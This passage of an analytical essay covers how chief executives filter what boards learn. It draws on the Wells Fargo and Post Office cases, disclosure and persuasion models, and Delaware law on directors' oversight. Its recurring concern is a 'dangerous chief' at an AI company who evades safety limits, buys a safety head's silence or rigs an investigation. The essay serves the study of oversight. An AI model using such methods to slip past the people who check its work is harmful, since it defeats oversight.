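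The committee instead heard about a single investigation, which had led to 230 dismissals. That number was accurate but bound to be low, because the investigation had flagged only employees with at least 50 suspicious changes to customers' phone numbers within three months. Staff changed the numbers mainly to frustrate the bank's quality-control calls. Directors had asked how many people the whole division had dismissed. Through selection, they got an accurate answer to a narrower question and came away believing that the bank had dismissed 200 to 300 people, mostly in Southern California.

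The directors could have noticed the omission, because the committee had asked for that exact figure and it was missing from the slides. Hernandez sensed that something was wrong and attacked the 50-change threshold, while other members complained about how long the bank was taking to work out the harm to customers. But the directors' own account doesn't mention anyone asking again for the missing total. They concede that management's assurances generally lacked detail and that they should have insisted on more.

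The division's head and its risk officer did the filtering, and they appear to have removed a figure that Stumpf, the chief executive, had asked for. But Stumpf already knew it. He had heard in late 2013 that the division was dismissing about 1,000 people a year. Two days before the committee met, he cited the 1% in an email to a colleague and added, "This is not systemic." He did not attend the meeting, and the directors did not get correct totals until well into 2016, so he evidently never passed the number on.

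The board could also hear about the division from Loughlin, who ran risk for the whole bank and reported to Hernandez's committee. But he depended for much of his information on Russ Anderson, who worked for Tolstedt. When Tolstedt learned that Lisa Stevens, one of her senior managers, had discussed sales pressure with Loughlin, she told Stevens to stop speaking to him and to others outside the division. When staff in Loughlin's department wanted more detail in a presentation to senior managers, Russ Anderson wrote, "I'd rather we did that verbally", because regulators would be able to read the slides.

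Outside advisers did not give the directors the missing information either. In 2013 the consultancy McKinsey gave them a 402-page report on how the bank managed risk. It mentioned the need to manage the risks of selling but did not describe the abuses. McKinsey's task was to assess the bank's risk department, so the omission was not necessarily anyone's fault. But a director could reasonably have taken such a long report as a sign that someone had looked for such problems.

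The correct annual figures came from a different part of the bank, the ethics office. Members of the audit committee asked for it to be more involved, and in May 2016 its head sent them a written report showing 1,327 dismissals and resignations for 2014 and 960 for 2015. They could therefore have guessed that the five-year total was in the thousands, even if the exact number in September was new to them.

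The regulator's case against Russ Anderson ended less clearly. In January 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2025), which supervises national banks, found that she had "repeatedly and consistently downplayed" the misconduct and had given its examiners false, incomplete or misleading information. It fined her $10 million and banned her from the industry. She appealed and later settled without admitting the findings, according to the OCC's order. Reg Report's *Former Wells Banker Wins Reprieve From Order Resulting From Sales Practice Misconduct* (2025) describes the settlement as essentially replacing the earlier order. The settlement carried no fine, Banking Dive reports, though the OCC still called its cases against the bank's former executives warranted.

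### The Post Office

The government-owned British Post Office used unreliable figures from its accounting system, Horizon, to prosecute people who ran its branches. The prosecutions began around 2000, the branch operators won a civil case in 2019, and courts began to quash the convictions in 2020. A public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams held its final open hearing in December 2024.

Several people had examined the problem long before then, including the forensic accountants Second Sight, and the Post Office had lawyers to advise it on its cases. Their findings and advice could have reached the directors in full, in summary or not at all. A summary of legal advice can leave out a great deal without containing a false sentence, especially if the person who writes it reports to the chief executive.

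Williams has not yet published his conclusions about who kept what from the board. He released the first volume of his report, on the human cost and compensation, in July 2025. According to The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame*, it did not assign blame, but it said the company's bosses should have known Horizon was faulty and had "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry will publish the remaining volumes together, which it says are much larger and more complex than it expected. It must first let the people it criticises respond, and Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026) reported that this would take until at least the end of August 2026.

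The witnesses gave different accounts of where information was filtered out. Paula Vennells, the former chief, told the inquiry she had been "too trusting" and had "no sense there was any conspiracy at all". If that is right, people below her did the filtering, much as at Wells Fargo, and she was as badly informed as her board, though a chief who had done the filtering might well say the same thing. Sir Alan Bates, who led the branch operators' campaign, said that civil servants and the Post Office were "briefing ministers in the direction they wanted", according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office scandal*. His complaint concerns the government, which as owner stood above the board. Facts could have been lost between staff and chief, chief and directors, or company and owner, and the directors could have been victims of the filtering at one point and responsible for it at another.

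### Keeping a board in the dark without a plot

Managers also tell boards too little for ordinary reasons. An article in MIT Sloan Management Review drew on interviews with directors and others close to boards, and on a focus group of independent directors, to explain why most companies had been slow to share more information. Managers, company lawyers and directors themselves feared that better-informed directors would spoil a good relationship with management by attacking its forecasts and starting to behave like managers. Extra figures and analysts' reports might also overwhelm part-time directors, some of whom admitted that they lacked the skills to interpret the more technical material. Custom was a third reason. New directors, especially those who had recently been managers, tended to ask for more detail, often to the dismay of their more experienced colleagues.

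These explanations are plausible, and in all of them directors share the blame. But they are also the ones people are willing to give an interviewer. Someone who says "We didn't want to overload the board" may be giving the real reason for leaving out a page, or an excuse.

Sharpe also describes mental habits that affect honest people. Confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes, makes a chief choose papers that support the current plan. Commitment bias makes people overvalue evidence for a decision they have already made. A chief who knows the business very well may also underestimate how much explanation an outsider needs. Directors, in turn, tend to trust information because it comes from someone in authority. For these reasons, Sharpe doubts that appointing a separate chair does much good if the chair depends on the same sources. Howard Schultz, who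 built up the coffee chain Starbucks, stepped down as its chief in 2000 and stayed on as chair. He later admitted that he had missed its strategic mistakes and "should have known more."

Many people in Wells Fargo's control functions needed no instruction to keep quiet about sales abuses, because they considered them minor. They believed, wrongly, that customers had lost no money. The executive in charge of operational risk until late 2013 knew that Tolstedt's division was losing about 1,000 people a year over the abuses, but she thought the number low and stable for a division of that size and did not raise it in her reports to the audit committee.

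### The honest optimist

A chief executive who believes in the company's strategy will choose much the same board papers as one who is hiding its failure. Both will include the good customer surveys, leave out the complaints they call unrepresentative, and compare this year with whichever earlier year makes it look better. The papers therefore don't show directors whether the chief executive believes in the strategy.

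Stumpf seems to have been an optimist. Wells Fargo's directors wrote that he "refused to believe that the sales model was seriously impaired". When he heard that the division dismissed 1% of its staff every year, he concluded that the other 99% were doing their jobs properly. Strong profits and favourable surveys supported his view. He told the team to include the dismissals in the presentation, which suggests he wasn't trying to hide them, but the committee still received the wrong number.

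But a chief executive's optimism is not always innocent. Colleagues saw Stumpf as someone who did not want to hear bad news, and he passed complaints about sales pressure to subordinates without following up. Sharpe points out that people often reinterpret information that threatens their interests instead of hiding it, because reinterpreting it is more comfortable. A chief executive who does this can avoid ever learning the fact that would make a hopeful statement a lie. There may be no clear answer to whether such a person deceived the board.

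A dangerous chief executive would benefit from the same ambiguity. An executive who honestly thinks a safety limit is excessive and one who plans to break it could both write that the limit is slowing the company down and that the safety team exaggerates. A director might try to tell them apart by asking for a specific unwelcome fact, which an honest executive should be willing to provide. At Wells Fargo, though, the request went through people who had their own reasons to leave out the answer.

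The bank's directors could not agree about Tolstedt either. By February 2016 Hernandez believed that she was deliberately misleading the board, while most of his colleagues thought that she was overly optimistic and had downplayed the problem. Investigators who later had the emails concluded only that she and Russ Anderson had "likely" withheld the numbers so that they could deal with the problem in their own way. When the board's pay committee met that February, several directors objected to treating her like the other senior executives, but the committee gave way when Stumpf insisted.

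## What directors can infer from reports the chief selects

Directors can learn about a chief from a report only if some kinds of chief are more likely to send it than others. Wells Fargo's directors heard the same presentations from Tolstedt and disagreed about whether she was misleading them. The presentations could not show who was right, because she might have given the same ones whether she was optimistic or lying.

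### An example with invented numbers

Suppose 100 of 2,000 chiefs, or 5%, are dangerous. Suppose also that dangerous chiefs and the others both send the board a clean report, meaning one that mentions no serious problem, 90% of the time. Directors then receive clean reports from 90 dangerous chiefs and 1,710 others, so 5% of the clean reports come from dangerous chiefs. A director who put the chance of a dangerous chief at 5% before reading a clean report should still put it at 5% afterwards, even after ten in a row.

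A dangerous chief may well take more care over the board pack than an honest one. If dangerous chiefs sent clean reports 95% of the time and other chiefs 90%, a clean report would slightly raise the chance that the chief is dangerous, from 5% to 5.3%. A report that admitted a serious problem would lower it to 2.6%.

Suppose the board now has an independent channel, such as a safety engineer whom the chief can't silence or punish. The channel produces an alarm about 40% of dangerous chiefs and 5% of the others, since innocent chiefs attract complaints too. The table covers the same 2,000 chiefs.

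| What the board receives | Dangerous chiefs (of 100) | Other chiefs (of 1,900) | Chance that the chief is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clean report from the chief | 90 | 1,710 | 5% |
| An alarm from the independent channel | 40 | 95 | about 30% |
| No alarm from the independent channel | 60 | 1,805 | about 3% |
| Alarms from two independent channels | 16 | about 5 | about 77% |
| The same alarm by two routes | 40 | 95 | about 30% |

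An alarm is eight times as likely under a dangerous chief as under an innocent one, so it raises the odds that the chief is dangerous from 1:19 to 8:19. However, 95 of the 135 alarms concern innocent chiefs, so a single alarm is a reason to investigate a chief but a poor reason to dismiss one. The absence of an alarm is only mildly reassuring because this channel misses 60% of dangerous chiefs.

A second alarm multiplies the odds by eight again, to 64 to 19, only if the two channels are independent, meaning that among chiefs of the same kind, an alarm from one channel does not make an alarm from the other more likely. If one engineer complains to a director and also to the ethics office, the board learns nothing new from the second complaint. Directors who counted it twice would put the chance that the chief is dangerous at 77% and might dismiss a chief who was probably innocent. Many real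 cases would fall in between. If two complainants work together and share gossip, the second complaint might be only twice as likely under a dangerous chief as under a safe one, and the chance would rise to 46%.

Reassurances that look independent can come from the same source. At Wells Fargo, the chief risk officer and the risk officer of Tolstedt's division looked like separate checks, but the chief risk officer got much of his information from the division's risk officer.

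All of these figures depend on the assumption that 5% of chiefs are dangerous. If only 1% were, one alarm would raise the chance that a chief is dangerous to about 7%, and two independent alarms would raise it to 39%. Nobody has measured how common dangerous chiefs are or how often any channel catches them. The 40% chance of an alarm under a dangerous chief could also fall. If dangerous chiefs found out who was talking to directors and stopped it, until alarms were as rare as under other chiefs, an alarm would no longer be evidence of danger, and directors would be wrong to take reassurance from silence.

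### When silence is bad news

In the example, chiefs send clean reports at a fixed rate. Economists have modelled cases where the informed person chooses what to reveal and the listener expects that choice to be self-serving.

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) analyses a salesman who knows several facts about a product and earns more commission the more he sells. He may conceal any of these facts but cannot misstate them, perhaps because the law forbids false advertising. If disclosure costs him nothing and the buyer can detect that he is withholding something, the buyer does best to assume that whatever he withholds is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything. Sanford Grossman reached much the same result that year.

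If a safety test is scored from one to five and directors know that the chief has the result, a chief with a five will show it. Directors then know that a silent chief has a four at best, so a chief with a four will show it to avoid looking worse. The same reasoning applies to a three and a two. Only a chief with a one has nothing to gain by disclosing the score, so directors can infer it from silence. Vague but true claims, which Milgrom allows his salesman to make, don't help the chief either, because a sceptical director who hears "fewer than ten incidents" should assume nine.

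A chief who answers a direct question in writing is roughly in the salesman's position, because someone may later prove a false answer false. The other condition is much harder for a board to meet, because directors cannot hold a missing test result against the chief if they never knew about the test. Directors also have to recognise bad news as bad. Buyers can rank products from low to high quality, but directors may not be able to tell whether a chief who moves three engineers off a safety team is weakening it or fixing it.

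In May 2015, Wells Fargo's risk committee could have noticed that management had left out the division's total dismissals, because the committee had asked for that figure. The buyer in Milgrom's model would have inferred from the omission that the total was terrible, but the directors accepted the smaller figure that management gave them as the answer.

### When silence means little

The accounting scholar Ronald Dye (1985) showed that this reasoning breaks down when managers sometimes have nothing to report and outsiders cannot tell when that is the case. Managers with good news disclose it, while those with bad news keep quiet and look the same as managers who know nothing.

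A chief can hide bad results more easily when directors don't know whether a test is finished. Suppose, for illustration, that a safety test finds a serious flaw one time in five, the company has finished the test by only half of its board meetings, and the chief reports good results but hides bad ones. Over 100 meetings, directors hear nothing at 60, because the company has no result yet at 50 and the chief is hiding a flaw at 10. Silence therefore means concealment one time in six. If the company had finished the test by 90% of meetings, directors would hear nothing at 28, and the chief would be hiding a flaw at 18 of those, or nearly two in three. A board can therefore infer more from silence if it sets a date for the result and asks someone other than the chief whether the test took place.

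Looking for missing reports helps directors with tests, which have dates. It does little to expose a dangerous chief's intentions, because no board expects a quarterly report on whether the chief plans to override a safety limit, so the lack of one looks normal.

### Designing what the board will learn

In both models, the chief decides whether to pass on facts that already exist. A chief can also decide which facts anyone looks for. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2009 working paper, published in a journal in 2011) models a prosecutor who designs an investigation but must report everything it finds. He and the judge both believe that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. She would acquit everyone without an investigation and convict 30% with a perfect one. The prosecutor instead designs one that implicates every guilty defendant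 and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it implicates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. The judge convicts all 60, even though she knows exactly how the investigation was designed and the prosecutor reports its results truthfully.

Persuasion of this kind helps the persuader only if the listener would otherwise do something the persuader dislikes. A board keeps its chief by default, so when the chance of danger is 5%, the chief gains nothing from an investigation and does best if nobody holds one.

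An alarm that lifts the chance to 30% changes this. Suppose, again hypothetically, that the directors will dismiss a chief whenever the chance of danger exceeds 20%. Without an investigation, they would dismiss every chief who sets off this alarm. A perfect investigation would clear the 70 chiefs in every 100 who are innocent. But if the chief designs it, it could clear all 70 and also 17 or 18 of the 30 dangerous ones. The chance of danger among those cleared is then 20%, so the board keeps them all, and the share of chiefs who keep their jobs rises from 70% to almost 88%. Every chief the investigation condemns is dangerous, so anyone who later checked its accusations would find them all correct and might well conclude that it was rigorous.

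This example makes the chief's position look stronger than it is. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that neither side knows the truth when the investigation begins, but a chief knows their own intentions. An innocent chief would gain from a perfect investigation, so choosing a weak one should count against the chief, much as silence does in Milgrom's model. But real investigations take time and sometimes accuse the innocent, which gives innocent chiefs a reason to want weak ones too. Directors don't have to interpret the chief's choice if they write the investigation's terms themselves.

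Directors still need someone to check the reports, and the chief may be able to buy that person's silence. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1986) models an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that the worker's job is easier than the worker claims, and can hide the proof but not forge it. The worker will pay to keep it hidden, in money or favours. The owner can prevent this by rewarding the supervisor at least as much for producing the proof as the worker would for hiding it. These rewards are expensive, so the owner also has reason to reduce what the worker gains from secrecy.

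The head of a safety team is also an intermediary between the board and the chief, who can reward favorable reports with promotion, a bigger budget or continued employment. A chief who expects to gain control of a powerful technology could offer more than the board could match with a bonus. It would probably be cheaper for the board to set the safety head's pay and tenure itself, so that the chief cannot use them as rewards, than to compete with such offers.

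### Whether a friendlier board knows more

These models all imply that directors should be suspicious. Adams and Ferreira (2007) argued in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* that less suspicious directors can have an advantage, because chiefs tell a watchful board less.

In a 2005 working paper, Adams and Ferreira model a chief and a board facing an unusual decision, such as whether to enter a new line of business. Sometimes only the chief knows which projects are worth considering. Directors have little time, but if the chief tells them where to look, they can use their own expertise to learn something the chief does not know. If the chief keeps quiet, they have nothing useful to add. Directors then choose how hard to monitor, which in this model means trying to take the decision away from the chief. If they fail, they can only advise. The chief likes advice but dislikes losing control, because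 the chief's favourite project differs somewhat from the one that is best for shareholders and because the chief values being in charge for its own sake.

Directors who know the facts monitor harder, because they gain more from taking over a decision. A chief who shares information therefore gets better advice, and a better decision if the board does take over, but also makes the board more likely to take over. Sharing raises that likelihood more when the board is more independent, since Adams and Ferreira assume that independent directors find it easier to oppose a chief. The chief therefore reveals the information only up to a certain level of board independence, and reveals nothing beyond it.

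The best board for shareholders depends on how much the chief values control. If the chief values it little, a fully independent board will still get candid reports. If the chief values it more, shareholders do best with a board just friendly enough to keep the chief sharing information. If the chief values it a great deal, a board that friendly would supervise too weakly, so shareholders choose full independence again and accept that the chief will withhold information. The exception is when directors have very little chance of learning the facts without the chief, as in companies whose work outsiders cannot judge. Shareholders then always choose a board friendly enough for the chief to share the facts, however much the chief values control.

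Evidence for this is limited. In a 2003 draft, Adams and Ferreira compared 358 Fortune 500 companies and found some support for the relationship they predicted between how intensely boards monitor and the chief's incentives. They also conceded that the central claim, about how much chiefs tell their boards, would be difficult to test.

The argument is plausible for an ordinary chief deciding whether to enter a new market, but much less so for a dangerous one, because the chief's reason for sharing information is to get the board's advice. A chief planning to evade a safety limit doesn't want advice on how to do it. If the advice is worth nothing, the cut-off in the 2005 model falls to zero for any chief who values control much, so the chief would confide only in a board that never monitored at all. Adams and Ferreira set this case aside as uninteresting, since a board whose advice adds nothing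 has only its monitoring role left, but it is the case that applies to a dangerous chief.

Their chief also has only one piece of information to reveal or hide, while a real chief has thousands and can choose which to share. A dangerous chief with a friendly board could discuss strategy, hiring and finances openly and leave out one plan. The directors would know more about the company than a stricter board would, and feel better informed, but they still wouldn't know about the plan.

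A friendly board does hear about more ordinary business, which can contain traces of a plan, such as an odd reorganisation or a request for unusual access to a system. A chief who sees nothing wrong with overriding a safety limit might even mention it to sympathetic directors. But the directors would still have to recognise what they had heard and act on it, and a friendly board in this model is by definition one that finds acting burdensome.

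In the 2003 draft, the chief fears dismissal, which is closer to a dangerous chief's situation. Directors judge the chief's ability from what the chief tells them, and fire a chief who turns out to be poor. Chiefs in the draft do not know their own ability, so good and bad ones make the same choice and directors learn nothing from silence. Dangerous chiefs, however, know that they are dangerous. If innocent chiefs were willing to talk to a strict board and dangerous ones were not, the board would learn something from silence, a benefit of strictness that the draft leaves out. The benefit shrinks if innocent chiefs also stay silent to protect their control, as many probably do.

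Shareholders in these models also know what sort of chief they have, but real directors don't, so choosing a friendly board relies on the chief being ordinary. In the invented example, that is true 95% of the time. When it isn't, a friendly board at a furniture retailer would allow some bad investments. At a company whose technology could help someone seize power, the loss could be far larger than everything the board gained from candour in the other cases.

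Adams and Ferreira suggest a way around the conflict. In several European countries, companies have two boards, one to manage and one to supervise. If one board advises and the other monitors, the chief can confide in the advisers without helping the monitors interfere. Adams and Ferreira note that an audit committee can do part of a supervisory board's job within a single board. But separating the roles doesn't inform the supervisors, who would have to get their information elsewhere.

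### Chiefs who prefer more monitoring

Baldenius, Melumad and Meng (2010) found in *Advising and Monitoring CEOs* that a chief does not always fill the board with advisers, even though doing so might seem a way to avoid scrutiny. The version they published in 2014, *Board composition and CEO power*, keeps this result. In their model, monitors are directors who try to find out what the chief knows, and advisers find out things the chief does not know. The chief wants to invest more than is good for shareholders. The board either makes the investment decision itself or delegates it to the chief, and if monitors discover what the chief knows, the chief has to choose the investment that suits shareholders.

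A board with many monitors has fewer ideas of its own, so it loses less by delegating, which gives some chiefs a reason to want monitors. When the chief's bias is small, the board will delegate anyway, and a chief who picks the directors picks fewer monitors than shareholders would. When the bias is just large enough that shareholders would want the board to keep the decision, the chief picks more monitors than they would, so that the board will delegate it. When the bias is very large, the board keeps the decision whoever sits on it, and the chief and shareholders want the same mix of directors. Baldenius and colleagues conclude that laws that push boards towards monitoring, such as the American Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, can help shareholders only when the chief's bias is small.

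They count former regulators and accountants among the likely monitors and former entrepreneurs among the likely advisers. At an AI company, monitors could check whether staff had followed the release procedure, but might leave the chief to decide whether a system was safe to release. A chief's enthusiasm for such directors is therefore weak evidence of good intentions. The model assumes that directors the chief picks will still act for shareholders, and that monitors have a real chance of finding out what the chief knows. A chief with a plan to hide would accept that chance only if confident that the monitors would look in the wrong places.

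A chief can also choose projects that are hard for outsiders to follow, widening the information gap until the board prefers to delegate. In the model, this works only when the chief's bias is moderate, because a board that distrusts the chief enough will keep the decision however complex the project is. Shareholders can sometimes prevent this by appointing mostly advisers beforehand, because directors with their own knowledge are more willing to decide for themselves, but few people outside AI companies have that knowledge.

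*Biased Boards* (2024), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Baldenius and two co-authors, describes a later model in which the best board depends on how much the chief knows. If the chief is well informed, the best board is either friendly or neutral, because friendly directors learn more from conversation. If the chief is poorly informed, it is either antagonistic or neutral, because antagonistic directors have more reason to gather facts themselves. The post mentions the OpenAI board's removal of its chief as an extreme example of antagonism. A dangerous chief knows their own plans perfectly, so a board that applied this rule would be friendliest when conversation was least likely to reveal those plans. But the model also predicts that boards will be less friendly when they can get information more easily. An independent channel makes information easier to get, so directors lose less by making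 the chief wary of them.

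## The legal duty to be informed and the right to rely on management

Delaware law, which governs most large American companies, gives directors who distrust a chief executive's reports a strong right to inspect the company's records themselves. But it gives them much less reason to use that right, because it also protects directors who rely on management in good faith and seldom makes them pay damages for failing to check.

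### Relying on reports and asking for records

Section 141 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* puts a company's business under its board's direction. Subsection (e) fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on what its officers, employees and board committees tell them. Directors may also rely on an outside expert if they reasonably believe that the question falls within the expert's competence and the company chose the expert with care. The chief executive can choose the expert on the company's behalf. The subsection refers to reports from a "person", so it is unclear whether it covers the output of an AI system. Section 141 also applies to corporations without shareholders, such as the non-profit that controlled OpenAI in 2023, unless their charters provide otherwise.

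Part-time directors could hardly do the job without a right to rely on management. According to H2O's *DGCL § 141(e) Reliance* (2023), part of an open legal casebook, nobody can expect them to verify every detail, but their reliance has to be both reasonable and in good faith.

Section 220(d) lets any director examine the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to being a director. If the company refuses, the director can go to the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, where the company must prove that the purpose is improper.

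Shareholders have a much narrower right, which Delaware cut back in March 2025. They can now normally see only listed documents, including minutes, papers that went to the board and annual accounts. Informal emails are not on the list (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands*, 2025). A shareholder who suspects that a chief executive deceived the board therefore gets mainly the papers the chief executive sent it. The amendments that took effect in August 2026 did not change either section. *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (Richards, Layton & Finger, 2026) describes them as three targeted changes, to the rules on share classes, dissolution and the revival of lapsed corporations.

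A dispute at Morgans Hotel Group tested how far a director's right to information goes. Laster (2013), in *Kalisman, et al. v. Friedman, et al*, a Court of Chancery ruling, described how Jason Kalisman's fellow directors had worked on a large transaction without telling him, although he sat on the committee considering the company's options. When he asked, he was told that nothing was planned. On 29 March 2013 a company lawyer emailed him notice of a board meeting the next day, with 11 documents totaling 385 pages. Another 77 pages followed that day. The deal would transfer a Miami Beach hotel and a subsidiary to firms that another director controlled. Every director except Kalisman voted for it.

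Kalisman sued, and the company tried to keep its lawyers' advice from him. Laster ruled that it could not, because a director's right to information is "essentially unfettered" and all the directors are joint clients of the company's lawyers. The company also argued that Kalisman might misuse the advice, but Laster replied that it could sue him if he did. A director can lose access to legal advice by agreeing to this in advance, or by becoming so clearly the company's opponent that they could not reasonably think its lawyers still represented them. A board can also openly form a committee without the director, which can then take its own confidential advice. Kalisman's colleagues could withhold advice only from 30 March onward, because that was when they first acted openly.

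These rules also help chiefs, who are normally directors. If directors quietly asked the company's lawyers about dismissing the chief, the chief might be entitled to read the advice. A separate committee with its own lawyers would be safer, but Laster says the board has to create it with the excluded director's knowledge, so the chief would be warned. A dismissed chief who keeps a board seat can still use a director's right to company information. According to Fox Rothschild's *Chancery Addresses Directors' Rights to Inspect Books and Records of Delaware Corporation*, John Schnatter, the ousted founder of the pizza company Papa John's, won an order in 2019 for other directors' texts and personal emails about his removal.

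Few disputes over directors' access to company information reach a judge. Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains Director Right To Information* attributes this to the breadth of the right, though directors may also seldom ask for anything a company would refuse. Drawing on a 2016 ruling, it advises requesting specific records, because a request for "all communications" might include everyday exchanges about ordinary business. Signs that a chief executive plans to get around a safety limit could well be in those exchanges, and a director would already need to know much about the plan to request them precisely.

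### Informed decisions

Under the business judgment rule, judges normally defer to a board's business decisions, but only if the directors informed themselves first. The Delaware Supreme Court enforced this condition against the directors of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, in *Smith v. Van Gorkom*. Horsey (1985) wrote for the majority that the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, had chosen a sale price of $55 a share by himself. Van Gorkom had the company's controller work out whether a buyer could finance that price, and told the controller that nobody else on the staff should know. He then took the idea to Jay Pritzker, a takeover specialist he knew socially, who soon demanded an answer within three days.

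Van Gorkom called a board meeting for the next day without telling most people its purpose. He spoke for 20 minutes, and copies of the merger agreement arrived too late for anyone to study. He did not tell the directors that he had proposed the price, or how he had arrived at it. He asked them whether $55 was a fair price, not whether it was the best one available. Most of the company's senior managers had opposed the deal that morning, and the finance chief told the board that $55 was only at the low end of the fair range. The directors approved the sale in about two hours. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at an opera opening, and neither he nor any other director had read it.

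The majority held that the directors had not made an informed decision and were personally liable. Section 141(e) did not protect them because it covers good-faith reliance, not blind reliance, and Van Gorkom had not studied the agreement he was describing. But the directors had plenty of warning that something was wrong. If a chief executive had given them two weeks and a thick board pack but left out the same facts about the price, he would probably have got the same vote, and the directors would have been much safer in court.

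The decision alarmed directors and their insurers. In 1986 Delaware let companies put a clause in their charters that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness. Potter Anderson's *The Omnipresent Specter of the Duty of Good Faith* reports that many companies adopted one. The clause does not cover bad faith, so shareholders who want damages now usually have to prove bad faith.

### Oversight

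A chief executive who plans to evade a safety limit would not ask the board to vote on the plan, so the duty to watch over the company matters more here than the duty to prepare for decisions. In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors had no duty to set up a system for detecting wrongdoing until something made them suspicious. Allen (1996), in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, took a stricter view while reviewing the settlement of a shareholder suit. Caremark, a health-care company, had paid consulting fees and research grants to doctors, some of whom referred patients to it. Prosecutors treated some of the payments as kickbacks, and the company pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in all.

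Allen thought it very unlikely that Caremark's directors had breached any duty. Lawyers had advised them that the contracts were legal, and the outside auditor had found no material weakness in the company's controls. He approved the settlement, but wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has reporting systems "reasonably designed" to give them timely and accurate information (quoted in McLaughlin and McGovern, 2020). Directors breach this duty if they never set up such a system, or set one up and then consciously ignore it.

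The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this standard in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties after employees failed to report suspicious transactions. The shareholders conceded that no "red flags" had reached the directors, and the bank had a reporting programme, so the court upheld the dismissal of their suit. For directors to be liable, the court required a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, which amounts to bad faith and so falls outside the charter clause. A board therefore has an almost complete defence if its chief executive keeps red flags from it.

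In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the same court limited this defence. Blue Bell Creameries sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received worrying test results for years, but the minutes showed no sign that the board had heard about them. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject, and no rule that managers must report such results. The company argued that it followed food regulations and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The court let the suit go ahead because the directors had apparently made no effort to monitor food safety, the most important risk for an ice-cream maker. The directors could not use their managers' silence as an excuse because they had never required them to report on it.

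The Court of Chancery reasoned similarly about Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the directors heard about it only when management chose to raise it. After the first crash, the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, assured them that the aircraft was safe, and they did not investigate. The court allowed claims that the board had no system for monitoring safety and that it had ignored the first crash, which was a red flag. Insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement. The judges in both cases were deciding whether the suits could continue, so they took the shareholders' allegations as true.

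In 2023 Laster extended oversight duties to officers. Shareholders of McDonald's accused David Fairhurst, its former head of human resources, of ignoring sexual harassment at the company and of committing it himself. Laster held that officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information about their own part of the business and report red flags upwards, and that they may have to report a serious enough red flag even outside their area. He later dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded to the warnings they received. The ruling gives the head of a safety team a legal duty to raise concerns, but that usually means reporting them to the chief executive. If the concern is about the chief executive, the officer presumably has to go to the board, and the duty doesn't stop the chief executive from firing them for it.

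### Fraud on the board

An officer who deceives the directors for personal advantage commits what judges call fraud on the board. In *Mills v. Macmillan* (1989), Robert Maxwell and the investment firm KKR were the two bidders for the publisher Macmillan, and KKR's offer included a stake for Macmillan's managers. The chief executive, Edward Evans, tipped off KKR about Maxwell's bid. He and the company's president then said nothing while an adviser assured the directors that the process had been fair. The Delaware Supreme Court refused to defer to the board's approval and ruled against the agreement that gave KKR an option on valuable parts of the company. It also blamed the directors for letting managers with a stake in the outcome become so closely involved in the auction.

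In a similar case, Rick Stollmeyer, chief executive of the software company Mindbody, wanted to cash in his shares and favoured a buyer, Vista, that he expected to keep him on. He told Vista early that the company would be for sale and hid the tip-off from his board. In 2023 the Court of Chancery ordered him to pay damages of a dollar a share. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld his liability the next year but cleared Vista of aiding him.

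Delaware's 2025 amendments made it easier to protect deals in which an officer has a personal interest, but under the Delaware Code, a vote by disinterested directors still protects such a deal only if the board or committee knew the material facts. An officer who hid them would have to show that the deal was fair to the company, or that informed shareholders had approved it.

This doctrine has limited use for a board facing a dangerous chief executive because it applies to transactions. A court can block a sale or calculate shareholders' losses, but a chief executive who misled the board about a safety limit might have sold nothing and cost shareholders nothing.

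### Having a system and testing it

Under these rules, directors deceived by their chief executive have to do little to avoid liability. Section 141(e) protects them when they rely on the reports, the charter clause covers carelessness, and having a reporting system is a defense to a claim of bad faith. A company with a safety committee, a quarterly safety report and minutes that mention a discussion of safety has most of what Blue Bell and Boeing lacked, even if the report is misleading.

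Checking management's report can even make a director's legal position worse. If directors commission an outside check and it finds something alarming, they have seen a red flag and must respond to it, a duty they would not have had without the check. A chief executive who keeps bad news from the board can therefore also protect its members from lawsuits, which may make them less curious than they should be.

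This argument is mostly right, but directors cannot count on the protection, because judges can treat deliberate ignorance as bad faith. Wells Fargo's directors had committees, reports and a good claim that managers had misled them. In 2017 a federal judge in California still let a shareholder suit against them proceed, because so many warnings about sales abuses had reached them. Insurers paid $240 million to settle it.

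Opponents of stricter liability usually argue that good people would refuse to serve as directors. Skadden (2014), a law firm, argues that directors accept the risks to their money and reputation because they believe conscientious work will protect them, and that this belief depends on being able to rely responsibly on others. The argument has some force. Delaware's legislature was worried enough after *Van Gorkom* to change the law within about a year, although that doesn't show how many directors would have left. AI companies would probably have more trouble than most finding directors, since few people both understand the technology and have no tie to the company. Directors who fear liability might also collect more reports and legal opinions, which would protect them without making them better informed.

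But the reply is an objection to making directors pay damages, and a board can test the reports it receives without that threat. Damages also do little about a dangerous chief executive, because they come after the loss and a chief who had seized power would have little to fear from a shareholder suit.

### Sharpe's proposal

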